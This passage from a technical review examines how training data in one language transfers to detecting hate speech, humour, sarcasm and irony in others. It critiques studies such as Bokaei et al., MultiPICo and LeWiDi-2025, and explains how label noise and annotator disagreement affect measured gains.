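The Persian loss must come from which other data the model saw, because the two training sets were nearly the same size and had nearly the same number of Persian examples. The equal-shares mixture scored 67 with 28,000 examples, 2,000 of them Persian, while the Persian cluster scored 83 with about 29,000, 2,060 of them Persian. One possible reason is that the datasets contradict one another. The Persian definition of hate covers attacks on political beliefs, for instance, while the English and French ones concentrate on minorities. Jiang and Zubiaga (2024), in *Cross-lingual Offensive Language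 Detection*, a review of 67 studies, also warn that merging languages can harm performance when the datasets' subjects differ too much.

The evidence for clusters is weaker than the table suggests. Bokaei and colleagues chose the clusters using test scores, then measured the benefit on the same tests. As a check, they left one language out of its cluster's training data and tested on that language. For the Persian cluster, all four scores were the same as when the language was included. German scored 93 after training on English, Spanish and French together, compared with 69 after training on English alone. Such a large jump without any German examples is surprising, and the paper does not explain it.

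Results from a related task do not suggest that specialising in a few languages is generally better. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect polarised posts in 22 languages, with one set of guidelines adapted to each. Systems built for a single language rarely placed well, and a team that entered only four South Asian languages consistently finished outside the top ten. However, the entries used different models and methods, and a system that covered every language may not have been trained on them all together.

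### What predicts a good source language

Bokaei and colleagues checked whether three facts about a pair of languages predicted its transfer score:

- Linguistic similarity compares lists of features describing each language's structure and ancestry.
- Overlap in time is the period that two datasets share, divided by the whole period that they cover. Persian tweets from 2020 to 2022 and English posts from 2016 to 2023 share two years out of seven, or 0.29.
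- Difference in size is |log N(source) − log N(target)|, where N is the number of hateful training examples.

Their rank correlations with the scores were 0.46, 0.35 and −0.19, where 1 means two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Squaring 0.46 gives 0.21, so linguistic similarity is associated with about a fifth of the variation in the pairs' ranking.

Correlations like these can't separate causes that occur together. English, French, Spanish and German are similar languages, and their datasets also cover the same years and come from collections that one research group assembled. The English and French sets share a definition of hate. Any of these similarities could help explain why the four transfer well to one another. The calculation also treats the 182 pairs as independent, though each language appears in 26 of them, so the correlations are less certain than the paper's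 significance tests suggest.

### Shared culture as a hypothesis

Linguistic similarity fails to explain one of the best results. Indonesian is less similar to Persian than English is (0.58 against 0.63), yet Indonesian training scored 79 in Persian and English training scored 56. The same researchers had found this pattern before. In Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2025), in *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian*, they trained Llama 3 on equal amounts of hate-speech data from three languages and tested it on Persian. English scored 57, Arabic 81 and Indonesian 86. They suggested that Persian, Arabic and Indonesian speakers share cultural references that English speakers do not. (Cultural similarity measures, like those tried for sentiment, played no part in either study.)

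A plainer explanation is that the datasets contain attacks on different groups. According to the 2025 paper, hate in the Persian, Arabic and Indonesian data is often about religion and politics, while hate in the English data is more often about sexual orientation and ethnicity. Training on English worked much better for detecting vulgar language in Persian, with a score of 77 against 82 for Arabic. That is consistent with the targets of hate being different, though swearing may also depend less on culture.

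In the larger study, Bokaei and colleagues present shared culture only as a hypothesis, which they based on reading examples and did not measure. They say they could not fully control for topics, platforms, labelling rules and annotators' backgrounds. The datasets differ greatly in these respects. The Urdu definition of hate includes profanity, while the Turkish one stresses threats and incitement. The Bengali posts come from YouTube and Facebook, and the Arabic tweets are at least two years older than the Persian ones.

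ParsHate gives an idea of how much the dates of tweets affect hate speech detection within one language. A detector trained on Persian tweets from 2020 to early 2023 scored 88.4 on tweets from 2022 but only 57.9 on tweets from 2013. Most of that drop seems to be because the early tweets are harder, since a model trained on all years still scored only 64.0 on tweets from 2013. On tweets from 2013 to 2015, the all-years model scored 6 to 12 points higher than the first detector, which is a rough estimate of how much a detector loses when it is trained only on later tweets.

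### Open abuse and implied hate

Bokaei and colleagues also read posts that one detector had classified correctly and another had missed. Detectors often flagged open abuse even in languages distant from the one they were trained on. The Persian-trained detector flagged a French post that combined a racial insult with a wish for the reader's death, and the Spanish-trained one flagged crude insults against feminists in Chinese.

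The Spanish-trained detector missed a Chinese post that disparaged women by recalling a Tang emperor and the family said to have ruined his reputation. It also missed one that used "little pinks", a label for young online nationalists in China. The Korean-trained detector did better on posts like these. In Bengali, the Urdu-trained detector often missed sarcasm that the Bengali-trained one caught, perhaps because the Urdu training examples are full of slurs and other obvious signals. The Arabic-trained and Indonesian-trained detectors both missed a Persian post that mocked religion through an idiom about desert people who eat locusts.

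These examples suggest a pattern but can't show how common it is, because nobody counted successes and failures on explicit and implied hate across the 14 languages. Some labels are also odd. One Malay post labelled as hate is a complaint about drivers who crowd motorcyclists, so a detector that flags it matches the label without necessarily recognising hate. The pattern agrees with Jiang and Zubiaga's review, which explains that slurs transfer more easily because a model can recognise them from the words alone.

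ParsHate does include such a count, and it shows that implied hate is hard to detect even when the training and test data are in the same language. Three annotators marked whether each hateful tweet was explicit or implicit. After training on Persian, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 had average F1 scores of about 84 on explicit hate, but only 4 and 6 on implicit hate. Only 7 percent of the hateful tweets are implicit, which leaves about 40 in the test set, and the models found around two of them. Since Persian training barely works on implicit hate, there is almost no gain for training in another language to match. A detector trained on Arabic that missed the same tweets would have done no worse than one trained on Persian, so its low score would not show that transfer had failed.

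Annotators also found these tweets difficult. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful, 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit, and 0.43 for implicit hate that relied on a cultural or historical reference. Such references also caused the most errors for the fine-tuned Llama model, followed by sarcasm and figurative language.

Sarcasm also makes hate speech harder to detect in Turkish. For *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) collected 479 sarcastic and literal posts about Greeks, Jews, Israelis, immigrants and refugees from a Turkish discussion site. Detectors trained on Turkish hate speech had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.83 for hate in the literal posts, but only 0.39 to 0.48 in the sarcastic ones. They missed most hate disguised as praise or politeness.

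GPT-4.1, which was given no examples of the task, made the opposite mistake. It found 82 percent of the sarcastic hate, but only 57 percent of the sarcastic posts it flagged were hateful. Its F1 of 0.67 is barely above the 0.64 it would have got by flagging every sarcastic post. The false alarms were often comments about politics.

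## Recognising jokes and sarcasm with training data from another language

A model trained on Spanish jokes recognises some English jokes, but it can do as badly as a model trained on English jokes of a different kind, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from language. Adding English jokes to Hindi-English training data lowered scores slightly more often than it raised them, while adding English sarcasm usually raised them. When models were tested on sarcasm in English or Chinese, training examples from the other language brought roughly 40 to 60 percent of the gain that examples in the tested language would have brought.

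### Spanish tweets and English jokes

Labadie Tamayo, Ortega-Bueno and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and two variants of it to decide whether a text was funny (*On the Poor Robustness of Transformer Models in Cross-Language Humor Recognition*, 2023). They used one Spanish dataset, HAHA, with 30,000 training tweets, and three English ones. HaHackathon contains tweets and short jokes. The Headlines dataset pairs real news headlines with versions in which someone replaced a word to make them funny, such as one about "haircut care subsidies". JOKER contains only wordplay.

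The table gives mBERT's F1 for the funny class. The second column gives the F1 a model would get by labelling every text funny, which follows from the share of jokes in each test set.

| Test set | Calling everything funny | Training included the same dataset | Trained on the other English datasets | Trained on the other language | Trained on the other language, test translated into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
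| HaHackathon (English) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| JOKER (English) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Headlines (English) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| HAHA (Spanish) | 0.67 | 0.87 | – | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Spanish training gave 0.76 on HaHackathon, 16 points lower than English training that included HaHackathon itself. But training on the other two English datasets also gave 0.76. Those two are small, with about 2,300 examples together, and neither contains tweets, so the Spanish data had an advantage in both size and style. Even so, changing the dataset within English can evidently lower the score as much as changing the language. On Headlines, Spanish training did much worse than the other English data, though neither beat the score from labelling everything as funny.

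Spanish training recovered about 56% of the possible gain on HaHackathon, assuming that an untrained model would do no better than calling everything funny. The JOKER scores are less informative because every text in that test is a joke. A score of 0.67 there means only that the Spanish-trained model called half of the texts funny.

Translating the test into the training language raised the score in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The abstract gives an average improvement of 11 percent on English texts, but the average calculated from the published scores is about 7 percent. The 11 percent figure matches the average for JOKER alone, where a model scores higher just by labelling more texts as funny.

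Translation also spoiled some of the jokes. Labadie Tamayo and colleagues tested this with models trained on all four datasets, which covered both languages. Translating the tests lowered mBERT's scores by 4 points on HaHackathon, 6 on HAHA, 7 on JOKER and 12 on Headlines. In one joke, India is peaceful because nobody there has any "beef". The Spanish translation replaces "beef" with the word for problems, which loses the pun. Despite this damage, a model trained only on Spanish did better on jokes translated into Spanish than on the English originals.

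When the team translated the texts into the other language and back, the scores hardly changed. They conclude that machine translation preserves the meaning of humorous texts. But scores on back-translated texts don't measure whether the jokes worked in the other language. "Two dyslexics walk into a bra" loses its point in Spanish, where the word for bra looks nothing like the word for bar, but the joke is restored when the Spanish word is translated back to "bra".

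### Different kinds of English joke

Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025), in *One Joke to Rule them All?*, measured how well humour training transfers when the language stays the same. They used four English datasets, cut to the same size and balanced between funny and unfunny texts:

- questions that shoppers posted on Amazon, including one about whether a banana carrier would keep out wolves
- "dad jokes" from Reddit
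- headlines from the satirical site *The Onion*, mixed with real ones
- one-liners

The two fine-tuned models, Mistral and Llama 2, each have 7 billion parameters and scored close to chance before fine-tuning. The table shows Mistral's accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Amazon questions | Dad jokes | Headlines | One-liners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon questions | 91 | 62 | 75 | 72 |
| Dad jokes | 69 | 94 | 68 | 71 |
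| Headlines | 65 | 56 | 97 | 62 |
| One-liners | 64 | 51 | 67 | 95 |

Mistral averaged 94 percent on the kind of humour it had trained on and 65 percent on the others. Measured from a baseline of 50 percent, training on a different kind of English humour therefore produced only about a third of the gain from training on the same kind. The fraction for Llama 2 was similar, at 0.30. The results also depended on direction. Mistral scored 71 percent on one-liners after training on dad jokes, but only 51 percent on dad jokes after training on one-liners, barely above the baseline.

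Turgeman and colleagues suggest that dad jokes are a more complex kind of humour, but the unfunny examples may matter more. In the one-liner dataset, these are news headlines, proverbs and sentences from a general collection of British English, so a model can do well by learning what news and proverbs look like. For the dad jokes, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the unfunny examples by changing real jokes as little as possible. In one joke, milk cartons can't walk because they "lactose", and in the unfunny version they "lack appendages". Learning to tell jokes from news doesn't help a model with such a pair. Mistral reached 94 percent after training on dad jokes, but this may be partly because it learned to recognise GPT-4 Turbo's style, which no other dataset contains.

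The third that Mistral recovered may therefore understate how much humour recognition transfers, because shortcuts inflate the scores of models trained on the same dataset they are tested on. The same problem affects comparisons between languages. If English and Spanish researchers collect their unfunny texts from different places, a model trained in English may fail in Spanish because its shortcut no longer works, even if it recognises the jokes just as well.

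Joke collections in different languages also tend to contain different kinds of jokes. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which tests whether models can spot harmful jokes, includes 2,000 English jokes and 1,000 Arabic ones. The English jokes were mostly puns, dad jokes and other wordplay, while puns were less common in the Arabic ones. A model trained on the English jokes and tested on the Arabic ones would face both a new language and a different mix of jokes.

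Variety in the training data helped somewhat. With the total number of examples held constant, using two kinds of English humour instead of one raised accuracy on unseen kinds by 2 points in Mistral and 3 in Llama 2. A third kind added little. Adding jokes from another language might therefore help partly because they make the training data more varied. Similarly, in mathematics, new English problems accounted for part of the apparent benefit of adding Russian ones.

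### Adding English jokes to Hindi-English posts

Many people in India write code-mixed text, which switches between languages within a message or sentence. One humorous post advises in English "Never take a moral high ground", then adds in Hindi that there are no railings up there and one could fall at any time. English training examples should be especially useful here because every post is partly in English. Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024) tested this in *Revealing the impact of synthetic native samples and multi-tasking strategies*.

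They started with 2,951 code-mixed posts labelled for humour and 5,250 labelled for sarcasm, then added English examples from one of four humour datasets or one of three sarcasm datasets. They could find no public Hindi datasets for either task, so they translated some of the English examples into Hindi with Google Translate. They trained each model on the code-mixed posts plus the English examples, the Hindi ones or both, and always tested it on code-mixed posts. Unlike in the experiments above, the models had target-language examples throughout, so the results measure how much source-language examples add to target-language ones rather than how well they replace them.

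According to the abstract, the additions raised F1 by up to 6.76 percent for humour and 8.64 percent for sarcasm. These are relative increases for one model, IndicBERT, whose F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.79 for humour and from 0.81 to 0.88 for sarcasm. The table summarises all the combinations for the four language models, using F1 for the humorous or sarcastic class, averaged over three runs.

| Task and model | Code-mixed data only | Average with additions | Worst | Best | Combinations that lowered the score |
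|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, mBERT | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 12 of 12 |
| Humour, XLM-R | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 8 of 12 |
| Humour, MuRIL | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 2 of 12 |
| Humour, IndicBERT | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 3 of 12 |
| Sarcasm, mBERT | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 4 of 9 |
| Sarcasm, XLM-R | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 2 of 9 |
| Sarcasm, MuRIL | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1 of 9 |
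| Sarcasm, IndicBERT | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0 of 9 |

For humour, the added data lowered the score in 25 of 48 combinations and raised it in 20, with an average change of −1 point. The best score from any model rose from 0.78 to 0.79. For sarcasm, the added data raised the score in 24 of 36 combinations and lowered it in 7, with an average change of +1.6 points, and the best score rose from 0.83 to 0.89. These best scores are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of dozens of results on the same test.

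The humour test also makes improvement hard to detect. About 60 percent of the posts are humorous, so labelling every post humorous would give an F1 of about 0.75. Three of the four models did no better than that after training on code-mixed humour. As with implicit hate in Persian, a small gain from English data therefore doesn't show that humour transfers badly. The sarcasm scores do reflect real learning, because only one post in ten is sarcastic and labelling every post sarcastic would give an F1 of about 0.17.

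MuRIL and IndicBERT, the two models built for Indian languages, gained the most. Extra examples from other languages may not help a model much unless it already handles the target language well.

Mazumder and colleagues found that the examples translated into Hindi had lost much of their humour and sarcasm, but this hardly affected the results. Averaged over the four models, the humour score was 0.75 when only English examples were added to the training data and 0.74 when only their Hindi translations were added. For sarcasm, both averages round to 0.83. Since the translations were nearly as useful as the originals, the models were probably learning something other than what made the jokes funny.

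Simpler classifiers that count words and short phrases did much worse with the added data. On sarcasm, the F1 of one of them, Naive Bayes, fell from 0.74 to between 0.32 and 0.42. Two of the three English sarcasm datasets are about half sarcastic, and training on them may have made the classifier greatly overestimate how common sarcasm is in the code-mixed posts.

Some of the errors after adding data are debatable. One post says, in Hindi, that the writer's India is still great, and ends with the hashtag "#Sarcasm". The dataset labels it as not sarcastic. Three models that had trained only on code-mixed posts agreed with the label, and after the additions all three called the post sarcastic. They lost a point for this, though many readers would side with them. (The next section looks at how often people disagree about irony.)

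### Hate speech as a helper task, and larger models

Mazumder and colleagues got better results by training a model on several tasks together, with shared lower layers and separate upper layers for each task. With hate-speech detection as an additional task, the best F1 scores were 0.83 for humour and 0.91 for sarcasm, compared with 0.79 and 0.89 from adding jokes or sarcasm alone.

Those are again the best of more than 300 attempts. Comparing matching combinations with and without the hate data is a fairer test. For XLM-R with a gate that controls how much the tasks share, training on sarcasm and humour together gave an average sarcasm score of 0.84 over twelve combinations. Adding hate speech raised the average to 0.88, so the benefit does not depend on one lucky combination.

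The gain may come from extra practice at reading code-mixed text rather than from knowledge of hate speech, since the hate data included 4,575 code-mixed posts as well as English and Hindi ones. Adding code-mixed posts labelled for an unrelated task would show how much of the gain comes from that practice. The helper task also caused new mistakes. All the jointly trained models in the error analysis labelled a serious complaint about religious intolerance as humorous, probably because of its hostile vocabulary.

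Larger models did not do better. Mazumder and colleagues gave GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Aya Expanse and Gemma a few labelled examples in the prompt. With code-mixed examples, the best humour score was Llama 3.1's 0.75, which is no better than calling everything humorous, and the best sarcasm score was GPT-4's 0.78. Replacing the code-mixed examples with English ones lowered GPT-4's humour score from 0.74 to between 0.56 and 0.62, and its sarcasm score to between 0.17 and 0.43. By contrast, Llama 3.1's sarcasm score was 0.21 with code-mixed examples and up to 0.51 with English ones.

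The team also fine-tuned the three open models with LoRA adapters. Adding English data to the code-mixed set lowered the score in 13 of 21 combinations and raised it in 4. In the worst case, Gemma's humour score fell from 0.77 to 0.23. The comparison shows that a larger model can be just as sensitive as a smaller one to where its training examples come from, but it is weak evidence of what current models could do, because these date from 2023 and 2024.

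### Sarcasm in an English sitcom and Chinese stand-up

People often signal sarcasm with their voice or face, and those signals might cross languages more easily than words do. In *SarcasmMiner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model, on video clips with sound and a transcript. The English clips are sitcom scenes from the MUStARD++ dataset, and the Chinese clips are stand-up comedy from MCSD. About half the clips in each dataset are sarcastic.

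A larger model processed each training clip eight times, each time writing out evidence from the words, sound and picture before giving an answer. Li and colleagues kept the explanations that led to the right answer and fine-tuned the smaller model on them. They then trained it further with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning used for the logic puzzles above. This training rewarded correct answers in the required format and, in the full version, evidence that a separate model rated as matching the clip. The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

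| Training | English test | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.64 | 52.20 |
| Fine-tuning on English | 69.05 | 59.68 |
| Fine-tuning on Chinese | 63.71 | 69.82 |
| Fine-tuning on both | 64.61 | 69.56 |
| Fine-tuning on both, then full reinforcement learning | 65.18 | 76.84 |
| Fine-tuning and full reinforcement learning on the test language only | 72.13 | 77.09 |

Training on Chinese instead of English lowered the score on the English test by 5.34 points, and training on English instead of Chinese lowered the score on the Chinese test by 10.14 points. We calculated the gains over the untrained scores. On the English test, Chinese examples gave 63% of the gain that English examples gave, and on the Chinese test, English examples gave 42% of the gain that Chinese examples gave. Both shares are higher than the one-third of the gain that transferred between kinds of English humour, though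 the models and measures differ.

Transfer may have worked better from Chinese to English than the other way because there were 1,893 Chinese training clips and only 841 English ones. This imbalance would make Chinese look more useful for English than it is, and English less useful for Chinese. The larger model also wrote all its explanations in English, including those for Chinese clips, so even the model trained on Chinese learned to analyse sarcasm in English.

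The clips also differ in length and style. The sitcom clips last under five seconds on average and contain about 11 words, while the stand-up clips last 14 seconds and contain about 64 Chinese characters. A comedian alone on stage is sarcastic in a different way from a character talking to a friend. Li and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the difference between the two directions to language alone. They say that separating the causes would take datasets that vary the language but keep the genre the same. A dataset of Chinese sitcom clips would be a good first step.

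Chance could also have affected the results, since the team trained each version only once and the English test has 181 clips. When they compared successive versions of their English model, the 95 percent intervals extended about 5 points in either direction. The 5.34-point loss is therefore close to what chance could produce, while the 10.14-point loss on the larger Chinese test is more reliable.

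In this experiment, training on both languages together showed no overall advantage over training on each separately. Reinforcement learning on both raised the average score on the two tests from 67.09 to 71.01, with nearly all of the gain in Chinese. Two separate models, each trained on one language with the same method, averaged 74.61. The combined model almost matched the Chinese model in Chinese but scored 7 points below the English model in English.

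Balancing the amounts of data did not solve this. With fine-tuning alone, cutting the Chinese data to the size of the English data gave 62.40 in English and 72.20 in Chinese, while repeating English examples gave 65.19 and 68.95. All the models trained on the combined data scored lower in English than the model fine-tuned only on English. Pooling the hate-speech data similarly lowered scores in some languages.

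### Surface clues and uncertain labels

Much recent work on multilingual humour measures how well a model performs in each language, not how training in one affects performance in another. Arampatzis (2026), in *Multilingual Humour-Aware Retrieval with Dense and Re-Ranking Models*, used XLM-R to search collections of text for jokes relevant to a query. The system did considerably better in Portuguese than in English, where it often ranked relevant jokes too low. A search system that matches texts by meaning can miss jokes that depend on the form of the words, so it can do worse in a language even when that language has plenty of training text.

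Epprecht (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Humor Detection and Interpretation in Large Language Models*, asked general-purpose models to distinguish German and Japanese jokes from ordinary text, without training them for the task. The models did better than expected, so Epprecht suspected they were relying on format and added two controls: unfunny texts with the same length, punctuation and dialogue layout as the jokes, and jokes rewritten to remove the humour. Tests of cross-lingual training need the same controls, because a question followed by a short answer looks like a joke in many languages.

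Even a careful test can have labels too noisy to show an improvement. *Few-Shot Prompting, Full-Scale Confusion* (Bago and Bakarić, 2025) compared human labels for humour in 6,000 Croatian tweets with labels from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement (kappa) was only 0.27 among the human annotators and 0.28 between the models and the humans. The two models agreed with each other much more, at 0.63, so labelling the data with one and testing the other would make humour look far less subjective than it is.

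## Irony in nine languages: when annotators disagree

Readers of the same online exchange often disagree about whether a reply is ironic. MultiPICo, a collection of exchanges in nine languages, records every reader's answer instead of a single label for each reply. In a 2025 competition that used it, the best system predicted individual readers' answers only slightly better than a program that always gave the most common answer. Such disagreement can make the gain from cross-lingual training look smaller than it is. But random errors in the test labels shrink the gains from source-language and target-language examples by the same factor, so they don't change the share of the target-language gain that source-language examples recover. Disagreement between cultures does lower that share.

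### The MultiPICo corpus

In 2024, Silvia Casola and colleagues released MultiPICo, a corpus of 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, each made up of a post and a reply. Crowd workers read both and decided whether the reply was ironic. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 506 people gave 94,342 labels, an average of about five per exchange, although some have only two and others have 21. The corpus also records each text's regional variety and each annotator's age, gender, nationality, ethnicity, and student or employment status.

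The number of exchanges in MultiPICo varies widely by language. Based on the counts in Huang, Abeynayake and Cui (2025), *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*, Spanish has 4,683, English 2,999, German 2,375, Arabic 2,181, Portuguese 1,994, French 1,760, Dutch and Italian 1,000 each, and Hindi 786. Each language has its own exchanges, so MultiPICo can't show whether Spanish and Hindi speakers would judge the same reply differently.

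*EPIC*, an earlier English corpus by Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, contains exchanges in five regional varieties of English, labelled by annotators from the five corresponding countries. According to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), the annotators disagreed on 66 percent of the exchanges, with nearly five labels for each. The paper also gives 69 percent for a hate-speech dataset with only about three labels per item. Hate speech seems to divide readers more than irony does, since its rate is higher even though fewer labels give fewer chances for disagreement.

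### One label or all of them

Researchers usually take the majority label as the right answer. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* states the underlying assumption that when two labels for an item conflict, at least one must be wrong. If so, voting removes most of the errors. For example, if each annotator independently mislabels 20 percent of exchanges, the majority of five annotators will be wrong on only about 6 percent. A single answer is also practical, because a program that filters posts must either hide or show each one.

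In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue that annotators can disagree without anyone being wrong, for instance because a text is ambiguous. They call their approach data perspectivism. In its weak form, researchers collect many labels for each item and then reduce them to one, while in its strong form they keep all the labels for training and testing. The simplest way to keep them is to include each training item once per label, so an exchange might appear three times as ironic and twice as not ironic.

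A majority can also be wrong when most annotators lack the necessary knowledge. If four annotators from Spain and one from Mexico label a Mexican exchange, a majority vote may discard the only label from someone who understood the reference.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a task is subjective. Few people would consider tumour grading subjective, yet Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer, slightly below the 0.27 for humour in Croatian tweets.

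### Predicting what each annotator said

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition was the third in a series for systems that model disagreement between annotators. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. Only one dataset, MultiPICo, included languages other than English. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each exchange, the label each annotator chose, or both.

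The organisers scored predicted distributions by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of each label:

distance = |predicted share ironic − actual share ironic| + |predicted share not ironic − actual share not ironic|

In one exchange, someone writes "Oh dear" and gets the reply "It's ok, wine has fixed everything". All three annotators called the reply ironic. If a system predicts 70 percent ironic and 30 percent not ironic, its distance from the annotators' labels is |0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0| = 0.6. When a system instead predicts each annotator's label, its score is the error rate. A system that predicts "ironic" for only two of the three annotators gets one label wrong, so its error rate on this exchange is 1/3.

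The table shows selected results on MultiPICo. Lower is better in both columns.

| System | Average distance | Errors on individual labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 28.9 |
| PromotionGo | 0.428 | not entered |
| McMaster | 0.439 | 31.1 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 30.0 |
| Most frequent answer | 0.518 | 31.6 |
| Random answer | 0.687 | 49.9 |

With two possible labels, the error in the predicted share of "ironic" labels is half the distance. Opt-ICL was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline, which predicts the most frequent answer. On individual labels, its error rate was 2.7 points lower than the baseline's, and no other system beat the baseline by more than chance would explain. DeMeVa (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) came second across the four datasets by showing language models examples of each annotator's earlier labels,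 but on irony it did not differ significantly from the baseline.

The best possible distance is well above zero because five people are a small sample. Suppose 30 percent of all readers would find a reply ironic. Five annotators can't split exactly 30 to 70, so a system that correctly predicted 30 percent would still be about 0.35 away from their labels on average. Opt-ICL's 0.422 is therefore better than it looks, though nobody knows exactly how much it could still improve.

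Systems did better on the competition's English sarcasm dataset, where annotators rated replies from 1 to 6. Opt-ICL's error on individual ratings was 35 percent lower than the baseline's there, but only 9 percent lower on MultiPICo. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that MultiPICo's large number of annotators made individuals hard to predict, but the sarcasm dataset has even more (872). The rating scale may be a better explanation, because ratings show more about a person's habits, such as always rating low, than yes-or-no answers do.

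### How much an annotator's background helps

In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) built the winning system on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They first trained it on more than 40 other datasets, many of which contain varied human answers, and then on MultiPICo. To predict an annotator's label, they gave the model the person's background and as many of their earlier labels as would fit in the prompt, about 16 on average. They then combined the individual predictions into a distribution.

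Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without background information such as age and nationality, the error rate rose from 28.9 to 29.5 percent. With only one earlier label in the prompt instead of many, it rose to 30.5 percent. Without training on MultiPICo, it rose to 31.6 percent, the same as the baseline.

An annotator's background therefore added little once the model had examples of that person's judgements. Background may still matter to how people see irony, but the language of the exchange and the earlier labels may already provide much of the same information. The McMaster team relied on background information and found nationality and ethnicity the most useful, but its system did not clearly beat the baseline on individual labels.

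### Translating the training examples

One entry came close to testing cross-lingual training. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to translate each training exchange into all nine languages and kept the original labels. Their model, XLM-R, therefore learned, for example, from German translations with labels from Spanish speakers. With the translations, its average distance fell from 0.451 to 0.411. If speakers of different languages had completely different ideas of irony, keeping the original labels should have made the predictions worse.

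The result is only weak evidence that judgements of irony carry over between languages. The model already had examples in every language, and the translations made the training set many times larger. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the translations with an equal number of extra examples from the same language. They also published only the average improvement, so the translations may have improved results in some languages and worsened them in others.

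Averaging five models trained on different parts of the data reduced the distance to 0.392. That is better than the winning entry, but it is the best of 16 set-ups the team tried.

With all their additions to the training data, Huang and colleagues got their best results in English and Dutch, and worse results in Portuguese, French, German and Italian. They suggest this is because English and Dutch had larger training sets, but Dutch had only 637 original training exchanges and German had 1,513. Annotators may have agreed more often in some languages, which would make their labels easier to predict.

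None of these experiments left a language out of training, so they can't show what share of the gain was recovered. Leonardelli and colleagues also point out that every annotator in the test had labelled training examples. The competition therefore didn't test whether a system can predict new people's judgements, let alone those of a new community.

### How random errors shrink a measured gain

Suppose every reply really is either ironic or not, and a fraction e of the test labels are wrong at random. A model gets credit when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong. If its true accuracy is a, then:

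measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives an equation of the same form for the probability of a label after random flips. When e is 0.2, a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent scores 62 percent, one at 80 percent scores 68 percent, and a perfect model scores 80 percent. A real gain of 10 points appears as 6 because the formula multiplies every gain by 1 − 2e.

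An error rate of 20 percent is plausible for a single annotator. Each annotator would need to be wrong about that often for random mistakes alone to explain the disagreement on 66 percent of the exchanges in EPIC. Taking the majority vote of five such annotators would cut the error rate to about 6 percent, and the 10-point gain would then appear as 8.8 points. This is a good argument for voting when the disagreement is random.

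Random errors don't change the share of the gain recovered. In the invented Danish sarcasm example, wrong labels on 20 percent of the test items would shrink the gains of 12 and 20 points to 7.2 and 12, and the share would still be 0.6. Noisy test labels of this kind therefore can't explain why English training gave only 42 percent of the possible gain on Chinese sarcasm. (The calculation is exact for accuracy and approximate for F1.)

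Labelling errors make estimates of the share of a gain that carries over from one language to another less reliable, because they shrink the gains while the chance variation in scores stays about the same. Detecting a gain that has shrunk from 10 points to 6 takes roughly three times as many test items. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculated how many imperfectly labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item. The number was surprisingly low for realistic error rates, so using a larger test is often practical.

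Random errors in the training labels also matter less as the dataset grows. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a quarter of the labels are wrong. With eight training examples, a model learns the mistakes, and its accuracy against the correct labels is 75 percent. With 32, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones at each point, and the model reaches 100 percent.

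The formula assumes annotators are equally likely to mislabel any reply and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for any number of classes. They allow some classes to have more errors than others, as long as the correct label remains the most common and the errors don't depend on the item. Under those conditions, a model that gets the highest possible score on the noisy labels is also the most accurate on the true ones.

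Irony probably breaks these assumptions, because a subtle reply is likely to confuse both people and models. Suppose half of the replies are obvious and have no wrong labels, while the other half are subtle and 40 percent of their labels are wrong. The average error rate is still 20 percent. But a true overall gain of 10 points would appear as 10 if the model improved only on obvious replies, and as 2 if it improved only on subtle ones. Training in another language could therefore seem to recover less than it does if it mostly helped with subtle replies while target-language training mostly helped with obvious ones.

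### When the right answer depends on the country

Suppose instead that Italian and German speakers each label the same replies consistently, but disagree about 20 percent of them. A model trained on the Italian labels improves by 10 points on those labels. If the improvement is spread evenly over the replies, the model improves by only 6 points on the German labels, because it gets better on the replies where the two groups agree and worse on the rest. The arithmetic is the same as for random errors, with the rate of disagreement between the groups in place of e.

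In this case the missing 4 points are a real loss. The model gives German readers answers they would consider wrong. More Italian examples would not fix that, and neither would a larger panel of Italian annotators, because the majority would still give the Italian answer. German examples could bring the full 10 points, so the share recovered falls to 0.6 even if the model understands both languages perfectly.

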